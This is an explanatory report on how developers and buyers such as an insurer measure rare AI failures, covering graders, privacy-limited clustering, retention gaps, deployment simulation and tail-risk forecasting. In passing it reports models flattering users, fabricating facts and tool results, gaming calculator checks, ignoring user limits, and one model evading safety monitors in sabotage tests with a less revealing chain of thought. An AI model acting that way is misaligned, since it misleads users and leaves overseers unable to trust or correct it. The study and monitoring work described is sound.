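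The Google researchers tested the system on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those found by a simplified version of Clio. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap was 0.907 with no privacy protection. It fell to 0.723 at the weakest privacy setting, then to 0.461, 0.271 and finally 0.078 at the strongest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest.

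The first increase in privacy removed only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic overlap. Liu and colleagues suspect that the system was dropping certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. The remaining descriptions were no worse than before, and a language model preferred them to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Someone reading only the descriptions would therefore have little sign of how much was missing.

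Even the strongest setting gives a fairly loose privacy guarantee. Its ε values for placing centres, counting conversations and counting keywords add up to 4, which allows adding or removing one conversation to change the probability of a given output by a factor of about 55. The guarantee applies to single conversations, so it is weaker for users who have had many.

The loss of detail comes mainly from searching without knowing what to look for. A developer that only wants to count a known fault can add noise to that one number. With ε = 1, the standard method adds an error of about 1.4 cases, which would barely affect a count of 37. If the developer could already recognise cases of unsafe help with self-harm, it could publish an accurate rate for them under a much stricter privacy guarantee than any that Liu and colleagues tested.

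### Counting a known fault

A developer that has defined a fault can count cases of it without waiting for a cluster to form. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or no more than about five in a sample this size. That is far too few to form a cluster with a minimum of 50, and too few to give a precise rate. The true rate could easily be half or double the estimate. These were improper requests from users of the consumer app, but a grader can count a model's failures in the same way.

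The grader's recall, the share of real cases it catches, limits how accurate the count can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports recall for a grader that looks for misaligned behaviour when OpenAI staff use the company's models as coding agents, which edit files and run commands to carry out programming tasks. Misaligned behaviour includes ignoring limits the user has set. The grader assigns each case a type and a severity from 0 to 4.

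| Test material | Share the grader rated 3 or higher | Share it rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 21 transcripts that OpenAI's staff had rated 3 | 97.6% | Not reported |
| 63 transcripts they considered borderline 3 | 69% | 98.2% |
| Severity-3 cases, with their type removed from the grader's instructions | Less than half | 95% |

The 97.6% figure rests on only 21 transcripts. OpenAI ran the grader ten times on each, and it missed about 5 of the 210 runs, but repeated runs on the same transcript aren't independent tests. Even if the grader had caught all 21 every time, its true recall could still plausibly be as low as 87%. Tests on known cases can also overstate recall, because they are unlikely to include cases that every method misses.

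The last row matters most for finding new faults. OpenAI removed each type of misbehaviour from the grader's instructions in turn, to test how it would handle a type nobody had anticipated. The grader still detected a problem in nearly every case, but usually rated it as less serious. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed more than half of these cases. The company was developing further checks to find unusual cases with lower ratings.

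All these transcripts came from coding work inside OpenAI, so the recall figures may not apply to other uses, such as summarising insurance claims.

Privacy measures can also cause grading errors. OpenAI removes identifying details from ChatGPT conversations before it analyses them, and it suspects that this leads graders to report some fabrications that didn't occur. For example, an accurate answer might look invented once the name it relied on has been removed.

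### Combining graders with clusters

Developers get more from the two methods by using them together. In a separate study, OpenAI regenerated responses to past tasks from its internal coding work, and the grader flagged misbehaviour in them. OpenAI then grouped the flagged cases by what the user was doing and what the model did wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. They showed that GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, and to start making changes when the user had only asked a question.

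Using a grader to filter out ordinary conversations before clustering makes rare failures easier to find. If 50 of a million conversations show a fault, they are 0.005% of the sample, but they could be 10% of the 500 that the grader flags. However, any failure the grader misses won't appear in a cluster.

Clustering can in turn reveal what graders miss. Anthropic compared its existing safety classifiers with Claude's ratings of how worrying 500,000 conversations were. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. In some clusters Claude's ratings of concern were much higher, and Anthropic learned that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. In others the classifiers flagged harmless material, including combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. The comparison wouldn't reveal a problem that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

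### What user flags add

Users can report a bad response, for example by clicking a thumbs-down button. These reports can alert the developer to a fault before anyone has defined it. Users also know things that a grader doesn't, such as whether a restaurant the model recommended has closed.

A developer can't calculate a failure rate from user flags alone, because users notice and report a larger share of some faults than of others. Suppose that in 100,000 responses, one fault occurs 300 times and users report 1% of cases, while another occurs 10 times and users report half. The developer would receive three reports of the first and five of the second, although the first is 30 times as common. Few users would flag calculator hacking, because it is hard for them to notice.

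Flags are more useful for building difficult tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response. OpenAI notes that these conversations are especially prone to error and don't represent ordinary traffic.

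### Monitoring all tool use

Developers can now run graders on all usage of a given kind, not only on samples. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model calls tools, such as a web browser. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that this takes significant computing power. A rare failure during tool use can no longer be missed because it fell outside the sample. However, a monitor with low recall will still miss many failures, and the system doesn't cover responses written without tools.

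Recall may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In deliberately hostile tests, where OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, the model sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if a new model's failures are harder to detect, the developer may record fewer of them even when the true rate hasn't changed.

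## What do developers' usage data miss that buyers notice?

A developer has vastly more traffic than the insurer but can still miss faults that the insurer notices. Much business traffic never enters the records that developers study, and those records rarely include what happened after the model answered. In episodes at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, users also noticed faults while the developers' own measurements looked normal.

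### Traffic that developers don't keep

Under zero data retention, a developer doesn't keep a buyer's prompts and responses after processing them, so its staff can't go back and read them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer some form of it, and Google hosts other companies' models as well as selling its own Gemini models. The table summarises current terms from OpenAI's API documentation, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

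| | Ordinary business use of the API | Zero data retention | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Leaves prompts and responses out of these logs, if it approves the customer | Can withdraw zero retention from specific customers after written notice |
| Anthropic | Doesn't keep prompts or responses by default | Stores neither, but may keep flagged content for up to two years | Keeps both for 30 days unless it has agreed otherwise |
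| Google | May log prompts that its classifiers find suspicious for up to 90 days; customers with a Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default | Customers must turn off features that store data, including some caching | Logs everything for up to 30 days on Claude Mythos and Fable and on recent GPT models |

Even when a developer keeps business conversations, it may not study them for model failures. OpenAI describes its logs as a way to enforce its usage policies, and Google may use its logs only to monitor for abuse. If a model misreads an invoice, nobody has broken a policy, so a system designed to look for abuse would not be expected to flag the mistake.

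Under zero retention, a developer can still check responses as it produces them. OpenAI's safety systems already examine each interaction under these terms, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even when it doesn't keep the conversation. A developer could in principle count calculator hacking in the same way. But when someone discovers a new kind of fault, the developer can't search past conversations to find out when the fault began or how common it was.

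Developers have recently wanted to see more of this traffic. From June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of data retention for the company's most capable models, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to look for such patterns without keeping the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that the company has since announced. In both systems, the conversations can stay in storage that the customer controls while software searches them for signs of danger.

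These systems could leave the buyer knowing more than the developer about some failures. OpenAI intends its system to detect both misuse and agents that keep working after the user has told them to stop. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI could count such alerts, but it couldn't tell which ones were false alarms unless customers chose to share the details.

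### Resellers, opt-outs and open models

Many businesses use a model through a cloud provider. When a company buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud provider handles the data and Anthropic's retention terms don't apply. The terms for the newest models are less clear. Google says customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says the retained data stay in Google's cloud.

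Individual users can also withhold their conversations. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Data policies* gave a five-year retention period for consumers who let the company use their Claude Code data to improve its models, and a 30-day period for those who refused. Those who refuse may well have the most sensitive work.

Developers see the least of how a model is used when they release it openly, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Google Cloud also hosts open models and leaves prompt logging off for them by default. The developer hears about a failure only if a user or host reports it.

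Some kinds of business are more likely than others to be missing from developers' usage data. Anthropic designed its new system with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries, and consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Businesses like these are the most likely to insist on keeping their conversations private. An insurer would learn most from other financial companies, whose traffic may be missing from the developer's records.

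If a developer can study a share c of its traffic, where the failure rate is p₁, and the rate in the remaining traffic is p₂, then:

overall rate = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₂

Suppose the developer can study only 60% of its traffic and measures 20 failures per 100,000 responses there. The overall rate would be 12 per 100,000 if the failure never occurs in the other 40%, and 52 if it is five times as common there. Grading more responses from the 60% would make the developer's estimate for that traffic more precise, but wouldn't show how often the failure occurs in the rest.

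### What OpenAI's main study leaves out

The failure rates for GPT-5.4 come from a sample with several of these gaps. Williams and colleagues excluded Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees' conversations, and any conversation with an attached file. They excluded conversations with attachments for technical reasons, and they caution that their rates best represent the traffic that remained.

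The study excludes attachments, which matters a great deal to an insurer because its staff mostly read claim forms, repair estimates and photographs. The study wouldn't cover this work even if a consumer did it in ChatGPT. Business software also gives the model different instructions and tools. A company that provides no browser tool will never see calculator hacking, and one that connects the model to its payment system may see faults that no ChatGPT user could.

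The study's list of 20 faults is also of limited use to a business. It covers content that OpenAI doesn't allow and misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The rates therefore wouldn't include an honest mistake, such as misreading a repair estimate.

In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues did study something like business use, with about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own staff. But those staff build AI systems for a living, and the sample included only tasks for which the researchers had a full copy of the code, so the results are weak evidence of how often the model would fail at an insurance company.

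A business buyer can therefore treat OpenAI's figures as evidence that GPT-5.4 is capable of a fault. To estimate how often the fault occurs in its own work, the buyer would have to grade the responses it receives.

### Answers without outcomes

A developer's records usually end when the user stops typing, but people discover many mistakes later. Suppose the insurer asks a model to check a garage's invoice, and the model approves a labour rate of $95 an hour. The insurer's contract with the garage allows only $80, but the contract isn't part of the conversation. A grader would see a clear answer with correct arithmetic. The insurer discovers the overpayment three months later, when it audits its accounts.

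If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't match a mistake that surfaces later to a log, even if the insurer reports it. The insurer can make the match itself if it keeps its own copy of the prompts and responses.

Coding logs often contain more evidence about outcomes, because a coding agent may run the program it wrote and see the errors. A typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the log includes their results. But a script might pass every test and then fail at the end of the month, when it processes a claims file with a blank row. The log would still show a successful task and perhaps a satisfied user.

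Developers learn about some outcomes when users return to complain. But a clerk who finds the wrong labour rate is more likely to correct the payment than to reopen a three-month-old conversation.

### Anthropic's three faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three server faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The models hadn't changed, but a buyer who received a bad answer couldn't have known that.

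| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray text, such as Thai characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
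| Compiler bug | 26 August | The system sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, which unintentionally raised that share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

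These rates are far higher than those of the rare faults OpenAI measured. Even the initial 0.8%, or 800 per 100,000, is more than twice the rate of GPT-5.4's most common fault. Anthropic had more than enough traffic to detect a problem this large, but none of its measurements picked it up.

Users began to report worse answers in early August. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change.

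The reports were confusing because users had different experiences. An insurer with 5,000 requests a month would have had about 40 misrouted at a rate of 0.8%. On Amazon Bedrock, where the rate peaked at 0.18%, it would have had at most nine a month, and on Google's Vertex AI, where the rate stayed below 0.0004%, fewer than one in four years. The bad answers also came in clusters, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go to the same one.

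Anthropic's tests before and after a release included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials with small groups of users. None revealed the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic attributes this partly to noisy evaluations and partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it can still pass a benchmark, though a person watching it work may well notice the mistake. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

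Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't freely search the traffic for bad answers. A user who reported a problem both alerted the engineers and gave them an example they could examine.

User reports kept helping after Anthropic had found the main causes. On 9 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced that it had resolved two faults and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. Three days later it added that one of the faults had also affected Opus 3. It had noticed user complaints about that model that matched the compiler bug.

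Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

A similar episode followed in Claude Code in spring 2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had lowered the model's default reasoning effort on 4 March to reduce delays. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) highlighted a bug introduced on 26 March, which repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning and made it forgetful. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the model's code worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that each change affected different users at different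 times, and that the API was unaffected.

Anthropic again had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. Users can therefore still notice a decline before Anthropic can measure it. The new server checks had not necessarily failed, since the causes were different from those of 2025.

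Users couldn't have found the causes by themselves in either case, because only Anthropic could compare the servers and knew what it had changed and when.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy.

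OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, before release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it. Automated evaluations also looked good, though none of those OpenAI used to approve releases tested for sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the new version.

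OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The fuller account on 2 May described several changes that had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

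Thumbs ratings therefore helped both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. If people tend to reward agreement, a more flattering model will score well in both training and evaluation. More ratings would have made the result look more certain without correcting for this tendency.

Here too, part of the problem was that OpenAI could see how users rated an answer but not how things turned out for them. A person who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy an enthusiastic answer and click thumbs-up, then regret the decision weeks later.

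This episode is weaker evidence for the buyer's advantage than Anthropic's faults are. The testers who felt uneasy worked for the developer, while many ordinary users had approved of the new version. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up about the flattery, but it doesn't separate the effect of public complaints from the effect of its own monitoring. It also responded within a few days, whereas Anthropic took about a month to fix the misrouting.

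OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and to invite some users to test new versions earlier. It also promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates, which would give buyers some warning of what to look for.

### Which failures each side is likely to notice

Developers are better placed than buyers to find rare faults that a grader can recognise from the conversation or the model's reasoning, such as calculator hacking and unsafe help with self-harm. They can also more easily spot a pattern when each of many customers sees only a few instances of it, provided they keep those customers' conversations.

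A buyer is better placed than the developer to notice a mistake when spotting it requires the buyer's own records, such as an insurer's contract with a garage, or when the mistake has a delayed effect. The buyer may also be quicker to notice a sudden decline in work it does every day, because it knows what the model's answers used to look like. But it can rely on noticing faults in these ways only when they are fairly common.

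Once users have described a fault, the developer can become better than they are at detecting it. In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance, or people depending on the model for support, wasn't yet part of its release process. By 2026 it had a grader for such reliance, and measured a rise from 12.6 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4.

Neither developers nor buyers are likely to notice a rare fault that shows up only in its consequences. Suppose a model approves the wrong labour rate on 5 of every 100,000 invoices. An insurer that uses it to check 5,000 invoices a month would find one such error about every four months, and would probably treat each as an isolated slip. A developer that sampled 700,000 of these conversations, each covering one invoice, would have about 35 errors in its records but could not recognise them without the buyers'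 contracts.

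## Can past usage data predict how often a new model will fail?

A buyer's count of failures applies only to the version that produced them, but a developer can reuse past conversations to test a new model. People ask ChatGPT much the same things in March as in January, so OpenAI can put January's questions to an unreleased model and see how often it fails. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced this method in June, and Williams and colleagues describe it in full.

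### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
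4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for each grader and count the faults. The share of responses with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a holiday and then asked for the total cost of the hotels. The researchers would delete GPT-5.2's answer to the second question and have GPT-5.4 write one. GPT-5.2's plan would stay in the conversation, although GPT-5.4 might have written a different plan and prompted a different question. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

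The researchers simulated GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using the 1.3 million conversations and 20 faults described earlier. Eleven of the faults involve content that OpenAI doesn't allow, and nine involve misaligned behaviour or awareness of being tested. Only the GPT-5.4 figures were true forecasts, because the researchers simulated the other two models after the fact.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of examples in each group of conventional tests.

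Checking the forecast against the result after release can miss grading errors, because the same graders produce both figures. If a grader misses half of all failures both times, the forecast can match the result exactly even though both are half the true rate.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already tests new models on difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover nine of the disallowed-content faults. Over three model changes, the real rates of these faults rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

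Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism. No model failed any of the difficult extremism prompts, so the test could not predict whether the failure rate would rise or fall. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where rates changed less, simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

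The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the real rates, all per 100,000 responses.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

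The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But for calculator hacking, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. If the insurer had relied on that forecast, it would have expected one case a year instead of nearly two a month.

Across all the models and faults, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some faults are hundreds of times as common as others, though, so any method that could tell the common ones from the rare ones would produce a high correlation.

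A harder test is whether simulation beats simply assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast p against the number of faults K that they found in N responses:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. Simulation scored better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). Its losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its gains on tool results.

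Simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't choose the better method for each fault.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own conversations. The simulated failure rates should have matched the real ones, but for the worst forecasts they didn't. The errors therefore came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, rather than from changes in users' questions. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was the software they used to generate the responses, and they have since fixed it. Later forecasts may be better, but the GPT-5.4 results can't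 confirm this.

### When OpenAI made the forecasts

The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the real failure rates until the next day, but the new forecasts still came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

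Simulation's March forecasts weren't significantly better than those from the difficult prompts (p = 0.13), but its revised April forecasts were (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The other mistake affected the forecasts from difficult prompts, and correcting it weakened simulation's lead over them (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues caution that this final result doesn't count as confirmation. Simulation did not significantly beat the old rates at any stage.

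The evidence for the method is promising but modest. It comes from one set of blind forecasts, which the company that developed the method made for one model.

### How rare a fault the method can find

OpenAI doesn't expect simulation to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages (0.5 per 100,000). Discovering an unlisted fault takes more cases, about 20 on average, which is why the audit's floor for GPT-5.4 was 2.86 per 100,000.

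Williams and colleagues assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of fault, and they wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them. Each kind could therefore have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The floor is the smallest rate θ for which:

Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10

The assumption that the audit recognises every new fault that appears ten times is weak. If the audit needed 50 cases, the lowest rate it could detect would be about 10 per 100,000. The researchers could test the audit on only one new fault, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the models. Finding such a common fault is little evidence that the audit would notice one with ten cases.

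A smaller sample also raises the lowest failure rate that can be estimated reliably. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. If it used that many to simulate the next model, a failure would again have to occur at a rate of 10 per 100,000 for OpenAI to expect 20 cases.

Much rarer failures are too rare to measure this way in practice. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. To expect 20 cases, OpenAI would have to regenerate 200 million responses, and checking each one for 20 types of failure would take 4 billion judgements. Yet at 5.2 billion interactions a month, the rough figure used earlier for ChatGPT, a failure this rare would happen about 520 times a month.

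More past conversations wouldn't help predict a failure that only a new feature can trigger. If a new model can make payments and the old one couldn't, few of the old conversations will include a request to pay someone.

### Forecasting from near misses

In February 2025, Anthropic published a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. It uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt will produce a harmful answer. If developers can measure this probability for each test prompt, they can see how quickly it rises towards the riskiest prompts and extend the trend to prompts they haven't tested.

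Let p be a prompt's elicitation probability. The method converts it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share often falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Anthropic fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To find the score Q(n) that only one prompt in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n and solve:

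Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln p by the same proportion, which is 30% in this invented example.

| Riskiest prompt in | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 14 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9.8 | 1 in 18,000 |
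| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.9 | 1 in 950 |

A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but according to the forecast, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce a harmful answer about once in 950 attempts.

Anthropic tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Claude wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used small samples of them to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, so they tended to overestimate the risk.

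A factor of ten is a wide margin for a buyer who wants to know whether to expect one failure a year or ten. Unlike deployment simulation, the method mainly forecasts the risk from the riskiest prompt, not the average failure rate. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. The small and large samples contained the same kinds of prompts, so the tests don't show how well the method works when real users send different kinds.

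### Why these forecasts can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, say the method tends to overestimate because of how it fits its line. It treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,001 prompt, but the average rarity of that prompt on a logarithmic scale is closer to one in 1,800. The fitted line therefore rises too steeply, and the error grows as the forecast extends further. Developers could remove this bias by changing the assumed rarities.

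A forecast is harder to correct when a kind of prompt is missing from the test. Suppose that one in 5,000 of an insurer's claims involves a flooded car with foreign registration papers, and that the model handles these badly. A test of 1,000 claims would probably include none of them. The forecast failure rate would then be too low, because the scores of ordinary claims provide no information about these.

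Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts from WildChat conversations marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, even though they typically extrapolated from 250 prompts to only about 2,000. Developers therefore have little reason to expect forecasts to be too high, as Anthropic's tended to be, when the prompts are as varied as those of real users.

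They propose training the model so that its riskiest responses follow the line. In a game where small models had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the approach has not been tested on models like GPT-5.4.

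### Measuring rare answers with fewer attempts

Finding a prompt's elicitation probability by brute force can take thousands of responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more readily, then collect k responses from it. Each response xᵢ has probability q(xᵢ) under the altered model and p(xᵢ) under the real one. If h(xᵢ) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the real model's failure probability is approximately:

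(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many responses, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

The same researchers showed how much small changes in wording can matter. They had another model rephrase harmful questions in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst rephrasing. If ordinary business faults are as sensitive to wording, an insurer could change its own failure rate by editing a sentence in its template. However, the experiment covered only harmful questions and small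 models.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. On one small open model, this needed up to 30 times fewer responses than brute-force sampling. That comparison tested how well each method identified the prompts that would ever produce a harmful answer, which is easier than measuring how often each prompt does so. The extrapolation relies on a straight-line pattern that may not hold for other models.

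Both methods require access to the model's inner workings. Developers have this access, and so do buyers who run an open model on their own computers, but customers of GPT or Claude don't. The methods therefore give developers a further advantage over most buyers.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Deployment simulation needs only realistic conversations and a model to answer them. WildChat provides conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the last response in 100,000 of these conversations.

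Estimates from WildChat missed the real failure rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. An outside researcher could use WildChat to tell roughly which faults are common and which are rare, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

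Anyone can download WildChat for free and use it to compare models from different developers. But its conversations come from users of much older versions of ChatGPT, and it may predict failures in OpenAI's models better than in other companies' models. The researchers checked its estimates only against consumer ChatGPT, so nobody knows how well they would predict failures in business use. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a new fault would have to occur in about 1 in 5,000 to produce 20 expected cases.

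### Replaying a buyer's own logs

A buyer can run its own deployment simulation if it has kept its prompts and the model's responses. Suppose the insurer has a year of records, covering 60,000 interactions. When a new version comes out, the insurer can send it the same prompts, with the same standing instructions, and grade the responses before switching. At 10,000 tokens per interaction and an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, this would cost $1,800, not including grading.

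In a few days, the insurer would gain as much experience with the new model as it normally gains in a year. If it found no cases of a fault, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the fault's rate at 5 per 100,000, compared with 60 per 100,000 after a month of normal use, though repeated templates would raise both limits. The insurer could also just about detect a change as large as the rise in calculator hacking, which takes about 62,000 interactions per version. It already has the old model's responses in its records and would only need to grade them in the same way.

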